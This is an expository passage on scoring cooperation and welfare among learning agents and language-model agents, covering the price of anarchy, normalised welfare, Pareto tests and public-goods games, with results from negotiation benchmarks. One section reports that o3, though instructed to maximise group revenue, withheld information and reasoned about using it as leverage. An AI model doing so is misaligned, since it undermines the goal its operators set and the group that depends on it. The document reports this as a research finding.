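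Stubborn agents also face a limit. Suppose the first agent plays its part of an equilibrium worth (4, 1) and the second plays its part of one worth (2, 2). The first agent cannot get more than 2, because otherwise it would gain by deviating from the second equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the second agent cannot get more than 1. The pair therefore gets at most (2, 1), which both equilibria dominate. To do better, at least one agent needs a policy that its partner could exploit.

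### Fairness between language models

Unlike Stastny and colleagues' agents, language models can discuss a disagreement, but they also have tendencies that no designer specified as a welfare function. When Shi and colleagues tested models as allocators, most favoured efficiency at the cost of severe inequality, though threats or temptations in the prompt could make them more even-handed. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) found that models preferred stricter fairness constraints than people did, yet acted more selfishly, and that the models' judgements depended on how the researchers presented the information. A developer who deploys a model as a negotiator may therefore not know which welfare function it will follow in a given conversation.

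In *FAIRGAME (2025)*, language models repeatedly played Battle of the Sexes (also called Bach or Stravinsky) and coordinated much less when their instructions gave them selfish personas.

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) tested negotiation between different models more directly. Two agents shared a supply of resources, and each had private projects that needed particular combinations of them. After exchanging up to five messages each, the agents made their purchases simultaneously. If their combined requests exceeded the supply, both got nothing. The table gives their combined reward as a percentage of the maximum. Under strong conflict, that maximum was about half the sum of what each agent could have earned with the whole supply to itself.

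| Pair | Strong conflict | Compatible goals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini with itself | 68.2 | 94.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with itself | 63.7 | 91.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash with itself | 56.8 | 76.1 |
| Sonnet with GPT-5 mini | 79.8 | 97.9 |
| GPT-5 mini with Qwen | 74.0 | 87.4 |
| Qwen with Sonnet | 63.8 | 85.1 |

Under strong conflict, two of the mixed pairs clearly did better than either member did with a copy of itself, and the third matched the better member's result with a copy. This looks like the reverse of what Stastny and colleagues found, but these models had not trained on different welfare functions. The scenarios were also closer to the symmetric concert game, because they were built so that the best joint result could favour either agent equally. Communication also raised the result for pairs of identical models under strong conflict from 18.0% of the maximum to 63.2%.

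Yao and colleagues count settling for an equal split among the models' main failures because it often left total reward below the maximum. That judgment depends on the welfare function. An equal split is a failure by any criterion if another available allocation would give every agent more. But if an equal split raises the worse-off agent's reward and lowers the total, it is a success when the criterion is the minimum reward.

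Totals can also hide how agents bargain. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining (2025)*, some agents running on GPT-4o obtained about as much surplus as people. But the people tended to offer one-for-one chip trades, in line with a norm of fairness, while the models tended to make large concessions. Agents using Bayesian statistics captured the most surplus, even though other players often rejected their offers.

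Chaki and colleagues had two language-model agents debate how to allocate scarce hospital resources. They gave one agent texts on an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or Rawls's theory, while the other had no framework or was biased towards certain demographic groups. The final allocation could satisfy fairness criteria that neither agent's own proposal met. But even the agents with a framework did not consistently follow it, so describing a welfare function to a model does not guarantee that the model will maximise it.

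Agents can sometimes agree on an improvement without agreeing on what is fair, provided that everyone gains over the disagreement point. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), three representatives, all played by one language model, voted on a plan, and any no vote sent every group back to its fallback payoff. The voters approved all 37 offers that benefited every group, and the losing group's representative vetoed each of the 83 offers that would have reduced its points. The failures came from the proposals. Two of the four available plans benefited everyone, but the proposer chose one of them in only 6 of 60 games. Showing it how many groups would gain under each plan raised that to 31, about what random choice would achieve.

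## Computing reference values and measuring the criteria from runs

After choosing a welfare function, an evaluator can score every run, but judging whether a run went well also requires a reference value, such as the maximum possible score. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained groups of five agents in several games. One group had a total reward of 15.75 in Escape Room, close to the maximum possible total of 17. Another collected about 1,353 apples per episode in Cleanup, but this result is hard to judge because nobody has computed the maximum for that game.

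To interpret a group's total welfare, an evaluator needs reference values, such as the most the group could have earned, what it would earn at an equilibrium, or what the agents would earn if they ignored each other.

### The planner optimum

The planner optimum is the highest welfare obtainable if one decision-maker chose every agent's policy. In a small game, an evaluator can find it by listing the possibilities. In Escape Room, each agent chooses at every step to stay put, pull a lever or stand at the door. Pulling the lever costs 1. If at least three of the five agents pull it in the same step, the door opens and every agent standing there earns 10. If everyone who isn't pulling stands at the door, the totals are:

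| Agents pulling the lever | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 0 | −1 | −2 | 17 | 6 | −5 |

In a game with many states, a planner that chooses the joint action $a$ and collects the sum of the rewards faces an ordinary one-agent problem. The best total obtainable from state $s$ satisfies

$$W^*(s) = \max_a \Big[\sum_i r_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, W^*(s')\Big],$$

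where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$. With a discount factor below 1, a computer can start from any guess for $W^*$ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until the values settle. The difficulty is size. The foraging game has 216 joint actions with three robots, but about 60 million with ten. The method also relies on the total being a sum over time steps. The minimum return isn't one, so a planner maximising it may have to keep track of what each agent has earned so far.

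For larger games, evaluators usually approximate the planner by training the agents on a shared reward. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, let each agent keep a fraction $s$ of its own return $R_i$ and divide the rest equally among the others, so that agent $i$ receives

$$R_i' = s R_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j.$$

With $s = 1/n$, every agent receives the group's average and gains only when the total rises. Willis and colleagues use the total that agents reach under this team reward as the benchmark for full cooperation. They then look for the largest $s$ at which agents reach about the same total.

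Learning from a team reward is difficult because an agent cannot easily tell how much of the reward its own actions caused, and some agents become "lazy", doing little while others earn the reward. Guo and colleagues therefore also train agents on mixtures of individual and common reward, which preserve some individual signal. In one of Willis and colleagues' seven-agent games, the highest average total was 540, from agents that kept 29% of their own reward. Agents that shared more, keeping 25% or 22%, had average totals of 510 and 524, respectively. These differences may be noise, but they are a reason not to assume that the most widely shared reward produces the highest total.

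An undertrained planner makes the agents look better than they are. If a group earns 60 and the true optimum is 100, its score should be 0.60, but it will be 0.80 if the planner's training reached only 75. Evaluators can inflate scores in the same way by using the best known method's result in place of the true optimum. Mohamed and colleagues' total of 1,353 apples is 96% of the 1,405 that one comparison method averaged, but 79% of the 1,710 that the same method averaged with different settings.

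One way to detect a planner estimate that is too low is to compare it with the scores of every other policy tried, including simple ones. In Willis and colleagues' version of Harvest, one agent alone collected more apples than seven selfish agents together. A planner controlling seven agents could keep six of them still, so its optimum should be at least about as high as the lone agent's score. A team-reward run that scores well below that underestimates the planner's optimum.

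The ceiling can also be set too high. This can happen when an evaluator tries many settings and uses the highest measured average, which is probably partly luck. Rerunning that setting with new random seeds, the starting values for a program's random choices, gives a fairer estimate.

### The price of anarchy and the price of stability

Agents can learn perfectly and still fall short of the planner optimum if the optimum is not an equilibrium. The price of anarchy, which Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1999, compares the optimum with the worst equilibrium, and the price of stability compares it with the best:

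$$\text{PoA} = \frac{\max_{\pi} W(\pi)}{\min_{\pi \in E} W(\pi)}, \qquad \text{PoS} = \frac{\max_{\pi} W(\pi)}{\max_{\pi \in E} W(\pi)}.$$

Here $E$ is the set of equilibria. Both ratios have the optimum in the numerator, so when equilibrium totals are positive, 1 is the best possible value and higher values are worse. The table gives both ratios for the three dilemmas from the first section, with randomised policies included.

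| Game | Best total | Equilibrium totals | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Chicken | 6 | 5, 5, 4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 8, 4, 2 | 4 | 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so both ratios are 6/2 = 3. In Chicken, the total of 4 comes from an equilibrium in which both agents randomise. Counting only deterministic equilibria would give a price of anarchy of 1.2, so evaluators should state which equilibria they include.

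Garrido-Merchán recommends computing the price of anarchy before attributing a poor result to the training algorithm. If independent learners earn 2 in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, a better optimiser won't help, because the outcome worth 6 that a planner would choose is not an equilibrium. If they earn 2 in Stag Hunt, they have reached the worse of two stable outcomes, and a different training method might lead them to the better one without any change in the rewards.

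For costs, the ratio is inverted, so the equilibrium cost is divided by the optimal cost. Suppose drivers choose between a road that always takes 60 minutes and one that takes 60 minutes multiplied by the fraction of drivers using it. The second road is faster for an individual driver unless everyone is on it, so at equilibrium everyone takes it and the trip takes 60 minutes. A planner minimizing the average time would send half the drivers each way, for an average of 45 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 60/45, or 4/3. A toll on the second road, equal in value to the delay that each driver causes the others, would produce the planner's split. Learners may never settle on an equilibrium. In a class of games that includes this one, bounds on the price of anarchy still apply to their average cost over time, provided each learner does about as well in the long run as it would have by always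 taking its best single action.

Papers define the price of anarchy differently. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) divides the optimum by the worst equilibrium, as above. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) divides its agents' final welfare by the optimum, so 1 is still best but lower values are worse. Unlike the usual price of anarchy, which is a property of the game, this ratio measures how a particular group of agents performed.

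Both ratios depend on where the payoff scale has its zero. Adding 10 to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma leaves the agents' incentives unchanged but lowers the price of anarchy from 3 to 26/22, or about 1.18. In Escape Room, nobody pulling the lever is an equilibrium, because an agent that pulled it alone would lose 1. The total payoff at that equilibrium is 0, so the price of anarchy is undefined because it would require dividing by zero.

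### Normalised welfare

Normalised welfare avoids this problem by measuring from a low reference value as well as a high one:

$$\text{normalised welfare} = \frac{W - W_{\text{low}}}{W_{\text{high}} - W_{\text{low}}}.$$

Calvano and colleagues' profit score $\Delta$ has this form. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for language models in social dilemmas, uses the Nash equilibrium and mutual cooperation as reference points for payoffs.

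The choice of low value can change the score substantially. Suppose a run earns 70 and the maximum is 100. Its normalised welfare is 0.70 if the low value is 0, but (70 − 60)/(100 − 60) = 0.25 if the low value is an equilibrium worth 60. Both scores are correct, but the first is the share of the possible reward that the group collected, while the second is the share of the possible improvement over equilibrium that it achieved. Raising the low value also magnifies noise, so an uncertainty of 4 points in the total is 0.04 on the first scale and 0.10 on the second.

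The choice of low value doesn't affect which algorithm ranks higher within one game, but it can when scores are averaged across several games. Suppose algorithm A earns 70 in one game and 90 in another, algorithm B earns 80 and 75, and both games have a maximum of 100. With low values of 0, A's normalized scores average 0.80 and B's average 0.775. If the low value in the first game is 60 instead, A's average is 0.575 and B's is 0.625.

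A benchmark for language models shows how much a score of 0.5 can depend on the low reference value. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) has two copies of a model play a game called CT-Bench, with instructions to be selfish. Each player must cross a 4 × 4 board of coloured tiles and pay one chip of the matching colour for every move. One player starts with 14 red chips, the other with 14 blue chips, and each also has 2 green ones. A player that reaches the far corner gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and one that doesn't gets nothing. The shortest route takes 6 moves, so if both players take it, they get 70 points each, for a maximum total of 140.

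In the main version, the players can promise to pay for each other's moves but can also break their promises. Of the 80 boards, there are 20 where both players can finish without help, 20 where neither can, and 40, called asymmetric, where only the red player can.

Wyse and colleagues divide the total by 140, which sets the low value at 0. But two players who ignored each other would get up to 140 on the first type of board, 0 on the second and up to 70 on the third, for an average score of up to 0.50. Without contracts, Qwen-3-30B scored 0.52 and LLaMA Maverick scored 0.97. With 0.50 as the low value, these scores become 0.04 and 0.94, which means that on this scale Qwen-3-30B's players gained almost nothing from being able to cooperate.

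### Testing Pareto dominance with noisy returns

Totals produce one comparison per pair of methods. Pareto dominance requires one for each agent, and every average return comes with sampling error.

To claim that method A is strictly better than method B for every agent, the evaluator can run a one-sided test on each agent's difference in average return, for example at the 5% level, and make the claim only if every test passes. This needs no correction for multiple testing, because a single failure blocks the claim. But the procedure can easily miss real dominance. In a five-agent game, if the tests are independent and each has an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, all five will pass only about 33% of the time.

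Ordinary dominance also allows ties, and no finite sample can prove that two averages are exactly equal. In practice, the evaluator can choose a small margin in advance, such as one apple, then check that no agent loses more than the margin, allowing for sampling error, and that at least one agent clearly gains. The second check needs a correction for the number of agents tested.

The sample size in these tests should be the number of training runs. A thousand episodes from one run give a precise estimate of how its trained policies perform, but little information about what another run would produce. Mohamed and colleagues chose their settings using two or three random seeds, then trained each chosen method from scratch on eight new ones. Language models often need no training for the task, so the important source of variation may be the set of problems. Wyse and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 five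 times on each board and found that its normalised total varied about twice as much between boards as between repeated runs of the same board.

Results from Mohamed and colleagues' three-agent version of Cleanup illustrate the comparison. The table ranks the agents in each run from highest to lowest return, then averages the returns at each rank across runs.

| What the agents learn from | Highest | Middle | Lowest | Total |
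|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 172 | 153 | 48 | 373 |
| Own reward and inequality, estimated | 257 | 223 | 209 | 689 |
| Own reward and inequality, true values | 361 | 243 | 216 | 820 |
| Own reward plus others' true rewards | 585 | 425 | 0 | 1,010 |

Sorting is reasonable here because the agents are interchangeable, and which one cleans can vary between runs. If one run's outcome dominates another's, its sorted returns are at least as high in every position. A run that fails this comparison therefore cannot dominate the other, but passing it does not prove dominance.

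The last method has the highest total, but a typical run of it would not dominate a typical run of selfish agents, because its lowest earner gets 0 apples instead of 48. The third method's averages are higher than the second's in every position, which suggests dominance. The data do not establish it, because the gap between their lowest earners is only 7 apples and the 95% intervals for those two averages are ±32 and ±14.

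#### Distance from the frontier

To measure distance from the frontier, an evaluator can compute the Pareto suboptimality gap from the second section, which is the largest amount by which every agent's return could rise at once:

$$\text{gap}(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi}\, \min_i\, \big[V_i(\pi') - V_i(\pi)\big].$$

Suppose a run ends at (2, 3) and the other available outcomes are (9, 1), (6, 3) and (4, 4). Moving to (4, 4) would raise the agents' returns by 2 and 1, so the gap is 1. If the agents' returns are in different units, a ratio is more suitable. Moving to (4, 4) would multiply the returns by 2 and 1.33, so both agents could get at least a third more.

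Because the gap is zero for some dominated outcomes, an evaluator may prefer to measure how much the total could rise without any agent losing. From (2, 3), the total could rise by at most 4, by moving to (6, 3). This measure is zero only for Pareto-optimal outcomes, but it still adds up different agents' returns.

In practice, evaluators know only the outcomes that some policy has reached. If better outcomes exist that no policy has reached, both measured distances are too small, just as normalised welfare is too high when the planner is undertrained.

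#### Beating the no-interaction baseline

Wyse and colleagues also record whether both players did better than they would have without interacting. This check is useful for self-interested agents, which have no reason to cooperate unless they gain from it. But it compares the outcome only with not interacting, so passing it doesn't show that the outcome is Pareto optimal. For example, if both players would get 0 alone, an outcome of (1, 1) passes even if (4, 4) was available.

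An outcome with the highest possible total can also fail the test. On an asymmetric board where the red player has a six-move route of its own, the baseline is (70, 0). If both players finish by shortest routes and share the costs equally, they get (70, 70), which is the maximum total. This outcome dominates the baseline in the ordinary sense, but it fails because Wyse and colleagues require a strict gain for both players, and red still gets 70. An outcome of (75, 65) would pass with the same total. LLaMA Maverick's score of 0.97 is therefore compatible with its zero successes on this test on the asymmetric boards.

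The best type of contract also differs between the two measures. Before some games, the models could negotiate an enforceable agreement about who would pay for which tiles, or about how many points a player would hand over after finishing. The table gives averages across six models.

| Contract | Share of maximum total, all boards | Both beat baseline, asymmetric boards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0% |
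| Tiles, enforced by a program | 0.89 | 6% |
| Points, enforced by a program | 0.78 | 10% |
| Tiles, interpreted by a language model | 0.75 | 9% |

Program-enforced tile contracts raised total reward the most. On asymmetric boards, they increased the dependent player's average reward by 68% but did not significantly change the independent player's. Payments in points more often left both players better off than they would have been alone, because the player who needed help could compensate the one who gave it.

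### How averaging hides inequality

Suppose two agents' returns are (5, 0) in one training run and (0, 5) in another. The average is (2.5, 2.5), which looks equal even though one agent got nothing in each run. The score therefore depends on whether the evaluator averages the returns before scoring them or scores each run and then averages the scores.

| | Average returns, then score | Score each run, then average |
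|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5 | 5 |
| Minimum | 2.5 | 0 |
| Equality (1 − Gini) | 1.00 | 0.50 |

To find out how equal the trained groups are, the evaluator has to score each run before averaging across runs, because the first agent in one run and the first agent in another may have only a label in common. Averaging each agent's returns across runs first instead estimates what an agent could expect before training if it didn't know which role it would end up with. The average total is the same in either order, so evaluators who usually report totals may not notice that the order matters when they measure equality.

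Averaging over episodes within a run is different, because the same agents take part in all of them. Mohamed and colleagues average each agent's return over many late episodes of a run to get $\bar R_i$, and only then compute the total, the minimum and a version of Nash welfare:

$$\exp\Big(\frac1n \sum_i \log\big(1 + \max(\bar R_i + c,\, 0)\big)\Big) - 1.$$

The constant $c$ is 5 in Escape Room, where returns can be negative, and 0 in the other games. For a fixed total, this measure is highest when all agents earn the same return.

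#### Taking turns and fixed roles

In Escape Room, three agents have to lose 1 so that two can earn 10. A perfect episode ends with returns of 10, 10, −1, −1 and −1, in some order. If the agents take turns equally, each averages 3.4 over a long run. If the same three always pull the lever, they average −1. When roles are fixed within each run but assigned randomly between runs, averaging over many runs would also give 3.4 for each agent, which would make fixed roles look like turn-taking.

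Mohamed and colleagues use exit rates to distinguish a shared lever role from fixed roles. An agent's exit rate is the fraction of a run's episodes in which it reaches the open door. They count the lever role as shared if every agent has a positive average return and the standard deviation of the agents' exit rates is below 0.20. With fixed roles, two agents have an exit rate of 1 and three have 0, which gives a standard deviation of 0.49.

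They used this measure to test a "standing ledger". Each agent keeps a running estimate of what everyone has earned in past episodes, and training gives less weight to an agent's own gains if that agent has been ahead. The table compares five-agent groups.

| | Total | Lowest agent | Spread of exit rates | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles | 17 | −1 | 0.49 | 6.96 |
| With the ledger | 13.1 | 1.3 | 0.13 | 7.50 |

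With the ledger, all eight training runs met the standard for a shared role, but the groups' totals were about a quarter below the best total. The agents had learned to share the lever pulling over time, but not whose turn it was. In one group, each agent pulled the lever on the first step with probability 0.35. Exactly three agents did so in $10 \times 0.35^3 \times 0.65^2 = 18\%$ of episodes, the rate expected if they chose independently.

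For continuous work such as cleaning, an evaluator can measure each agent's share. In five-agent Cleanup, any two agents would do 40% of the cleaning if it were split equally. Agents trained to value others' true rewards collected 1,530 apples, but the two lowest earners did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest agent got nothing. With the most even method, the two lowest earners did 51% of the cleaning, and the agents collected 1,353 apples, of which the poorest got about 250.

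Agents that can coordinate can take turns at a job that lowers their own return without reducing the total. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) describes a system in which one language model rewrites the instructions for another that writes policies for Cleanup. When the goal was to maximise the minimum return, the rewritten instructions had agents rotate cleaning duty on a timed schedule. They included, as a warning, an example in which eight agents earn 200 each and two lose 100 each, for a total of 1,400. If the agents shared the same work and apples evenly, each would get 140, raising the minimum from −100 to 140. Returns have to be averaged over at least one full rotation, or turn-taking will look like fixed roles.

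### Separating unwillingness from inability

A group may score far below the planner optimum because its agents won't cooperate or because they can't do the task. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) reports an experiment designed to distinguish these causes. Ten copies of a language model worked together for 20 rounds. Each started with different pieces of information and always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces. Agents could ask for pieces, send them and submit finished tasks. Sending carried no penalty, and the sender kept its own copy. Every agent was instructed to maximise the group's total revenue, so this was not a social dilemma.

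To get a high reference value, Yadav and colleagues wrote a simple program that requests every missing piece, answers every request and submits tasks as soon as possible. Ten copies of it completed 204 tasks on average, and the models' scores are percentages of that number. They then automated one side of the exchange at a time. The models had to decide whether to answer requests when the system made them all, and had to ask for the right pieces and submit their work when the system answered every request.

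| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

The last two columns show that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which both look weak in the other columns, had opposite problems. o3 did almost perfectly when it could count on getting answers, but badly when the group depended on answers from o3. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared well but struggled to ask for pieces and submit tasks.

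Other evidence supports the diagnosis for o3. About 39% of its private reasoning entries mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. A bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece of information shared raised its output from 34 tasks to 100.

The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling to share is weaker. Automating its requests lowered its score from 50.4% to 17.2%, and unwillingness alone doesn't easily explain that drop, because the model had shared enough to reach the higher score before. Messages per completed task rose from 4.4 to 23.3, and the agents submitted only 61% of the tasks they had the information to complete, down from 95%. Almost none of o3-mini's private reasoning mentioned withholding. The number of requests may have overwhelmed the model, in which case this condition also partly measured ability.

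The evidence for the title's claim about capability is also limited. General capability and baseline performance were almost uncorrelated across the eight models (r = 0.16), but eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction.

The true planner optimum is probably well above 204 tasks. The rules allow unlimited sharing without a request, so every agent could send everything it knows to everyone else in the first round. Each agent could then complete two tasks per round from the second round on, for a total of about 380 (10 agents × 2 tasks × 19 rounds). The best group, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 161 tasks, which is 79% of 204 but only 42% of 380. The ranking of the models is the same with either reference value.

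## Scoring public-goods games

An evaluator can calculate every reference value exactly in the simplest public-goods games. In the standard linear version, each of $n$ agents has one unit, which it either keeps or contributes. A kept unit is worth 1 to its owner, while a contributed unit grows to $k$ units that all agents share equally, including those that contributed nothing. With $c$ contributors, each agent receives $kc/n$, plus 1 if it kept its unit. The game is a social dilemma when $k$ lies between 1 and $n$.

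The table shows the outcomes for four agents with $k = 2$.

| Free riders | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each contributor gets | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | – |
| Each free rider gets | – | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Pareto optimal | yes | yes | no | no | no |

An agent that switches from contributing to free riding keeps its unit, worth 1, but loses the 0.5 the unit would have returned to it, a net gain of 0.5. The other three agents lose 0.5 each, so the total falls by 1. The gain from switching is the same however many others contribute, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to free ride. The price of anarchy is 8/4 = 2, and in general it equals $k$.

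Total welfare is $n + (k-1)c$, so each contributor adds $k-1$. If universal free riding scores 0 and universal contribution scores 1, normalised welfare is $c/n$, which in this game is the same as the contribution rate.

### Free riders who pass the Pareto test

The outcome with one free rider, (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 2.5), is Pareto optimal. An agent gets 2.5, the highest payoff in this game, only by free riding while all the others contribute, so every other outcome would leave this free rider worse off. With two free riders, the payoffs are (1, 1, 2, 2), and universal contribution dominates them because the contributors would rise from 1 to 2 and the free riders would still get 2.

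The same comparison works for a group of any size. If $d$ agents free ride, each of them gets $k(n-d)/n + 1$. A contributor never gets more than $k$, the payoff when everyone contributes. The free riders are better off than any contributor could be if

$$\frac{k(n-d)}{n} + 1 > k, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad d < \frac{n}{k}.$$

When $d$ is below $n/k$, no outcome dominates the current one. A dominating outcome would have to let all $d$ free riders continue free riding and have at least as many contributors as before, or the free riders' payoffs would fall. The other $n - d$ agents would then all have to contribute, which they already do, so the outcome would be unchanged. When $d$ is $n/k$ or more, universal contribution dominates.

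The Pareto test is no stricter when agents can randomise jointly. Suppose the payoffs are summed with a positive weight $w_i$ on each agent $i$. If agent $i$ contributes, the sum gains $k/n$ times the total weight and loses $w_i$, so free riding by agent $i$ raises the sum when $w_i$ is more than $k$ times the average weight. Any number of agents below $n/k$ can have weights that large. Every outcome with fewer than $n/k$ free riders therefore maximises some positively weighted sum, which makes it Pareto optimal even among mixtures. In the four-agent game, a weight of 4 on the free rider and 1 on each contributor gives a score of 14.5, against 14 for universal contribution. An outcome can thus pass the Pareto test by maximising a sum that counts each free rider more than $k$ times as much as the average agent.

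In a large group, an outcome can pass the test even with a lot of free riding. Here are some outcomes for 100 agents with $k = 2$.

| Free riders | 0 | 49 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each contributor gets | 2 | 1.02 | 1.00 | – |
| Each free rider gets | – | 2.02 | 2.00 | 1 |
| Total | 200 | 151 | 150 | 100 |
| Pareto optimal | yes | yes | no | no |

With 49 free riders, the group loses almost half of what it could gain from cooperating, and the contributors get barely more than they would if nobody contributed. The outcome still passes, but one more free rider would make it fail, even though the total would drop by only 1, from 151 to 150.

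Pareto optimality becomes a weaker test as $k$ falls. With $k = 1.25$, an outcome in which 79 of the 100 agents free ride is still Pareto optimal, even though the 21 contributors get about 0.26 each, far less than the 1 they would each have if everyone kept their unit.

### When extra contributors lower the total

Some public goods need a minimum number of contributors, and extra contributors add no benefit. Suppose four agents each have a unit worth 1, and everyone receives a benefit of 2 if at least two agents give up their unit.

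| Contributors | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each contributor gets | – | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Each free rider gets | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | – |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Normalised welfare | 0.14 | 0 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

The total is lowest with one contributor, whose contribution produces no benefit, and highest with exactly two. The third and fourth contributors each give up 1 and add no benefit. A group with a contribution rate of 100% therefore has a lower total than one with a rate of 50%, and a group with a rate of 25% has a lower total than a group in which nobody contributes.

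Only outcomes with exactly two contributors pass the Pareto test in this game. For example, (2, 2, 3, 3) dominates universal contribution, which pays (2, 2, 2, 2). These outcomes are also equilibria, since a contributor who withdrew would drop from 2 to 1 and a free rider who joined in would drop from 3 to 2. In the only other deterministic equilibrium, nobody contributes.

The right contribution rate does not guarantee the right result. If each agent tosses its own fair coin, half of them contribute on average, but exactly two contribute only 37.5% of the time. The expected total is 7.5, lower than when everybody contributes. The evaluator therefore needs the number of contributors in each round, not just an average over rounds.

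Tests of language models show how far the two scores can diverge. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested seven families of open models before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. One game was the volunteer's dilemma, a threshold game in which one contributor is enough and extra volunteers bear the cost without adding any benefit. When volunteering cost 12.5% of each agent's benefit, the raw models volunteered 81% of the time and the fully trained ones 46%. When it cost 87.5%, the rates were 70% and 34%.

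The raw models were more cooperative at both costs, but they would not always earn more. Suppose that three agents volunteer independently at these rates and that the benefit is worth 1 to each. At the low cost, the raw models' rate gives an expected total of 2.68 and the trained models' rate gives 2.36. At the high cost the order reverses, with 1.08 for the raw models and 1.24 for the trained ones. (The groups' actual totals depend on how often their members volunteered in the same round.)

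### Strategies written by language models

Both games appear, with the same payoffs for groups of four, in the largest test of language models in public-goods games so far. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when very many people send AI assistants into the same social dilemma. Asking a model for a decision every round would be slow and expensive with hundreds of agents, so they had the model describe a strategy once in words and then translate it into a short program that played the game.

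The prompts asked either for a collective strategy, using words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", or for a selfish one, using words such as "opportunistic" and "self-interested". Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies of each kind for each of three games, 9,216 in all. Two were the linear game and the threshold game, in which half of the group had to contribute. The third was a commons game, in which agents draw on a stock that regrows and a cooperator takes half as much as a defector. Each game lasted 20 rounds. The strategies were programs that could see how many others had cooperated in previous rounds, but not who, and could not communicate.

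To compare the strategies, Willis and colleagues ran each one against every possible history of a four-agent, seven-round game. The table gives the average cooperation rates.

| Model | Linear: collective / selfish | Threshold: collective / selfish | Commons: collective / selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% / 8% | 79% / 19% | 51% / 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% / 14% | 70% / 22% | 33% / 12% |
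| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% / 9% | 91% / 24% | 67% / 15% |

All three models responded differently to the two instructions. But these averages are a poor indicator of welfare, partly because three-quarters of the possible histories lead up to the seventh and last round, when selfish strategies almost always defect. By these averages, Gemini's selfish strategies were nearly as uncooperative as the other models' in the linear game, but they cooperated far more often in the earlier rounds.

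#### Results by model and group size

Willis and colleagues next tested groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256, combining collective and selfish strategies from the same model in every proportion. They scored each group by normalised welfare, where 0 is the lowest total welfare the game allows and 1 is the highest.

In the linear game, Gemini's groups did well even when all their strategies were selfish. Claude's and GPT's groups collapsed when the share of collective strategies fell to around 40%, and GPT's groups with a selfish majority earned close to the minimum.

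Two of GPT's programs, the ones closest to the average of its collective and selfish sets, suggest why the collapse is so sudden. The collective program contributes in the first round and continues as long as at least half of the group contributed in the previous round. The selfish program free rides at first, starts contributing once at least half of the others have contributed for two rounds in a row, and stops permanently after two rounds in which fewer than half did. It also free rides in the last round. In a group of four with two of each, the selfish programs contribute from round 3 to round 19, and normalised welfare is 0.93. If a third selfish program replaces one of the collective ones, the remaining collective program stops after one round, no program contributes again, and normalised welfare is 0.01.

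In the threshold game, groups did best when about half of their strategies were collective, and groups with more contributed too much. Claude's groups needed about 40% collective strategies for high welfare, compared with 45% for GPT and 50% for Gemini. When most strategies were selfish, results worsened faster in larger groups.

Gemini's advantage reversed in the commons game. Gemini's groups of four did well with any mixture of strategies, but its groups of 64 reached only half of the possible welfare even when every strategy was collective. Claude's and GPT's all-collective groups did well at every size. A developer who had tested only groups of four would have ranked Gemini's strategies as the safest for the commons.

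#### What happens when users copy each other

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could change their choice of model and attitude. In each generation, every user's assistant played at least four games in randomly formed groups. Each user then looked at one other user, chosen at random, and copied that user's choice with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\pi_j - \pi_i)}},$$

where $\pi_i$ is the user's own payoff and $\pi_j$ the other's, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Users with equal payoffs copy half the time, and even the largest possible difference raises that only to 73%. Occasionally a user switched at random. The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations.

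| | Linear | Threshold | Commons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of 4: normalised welfare | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
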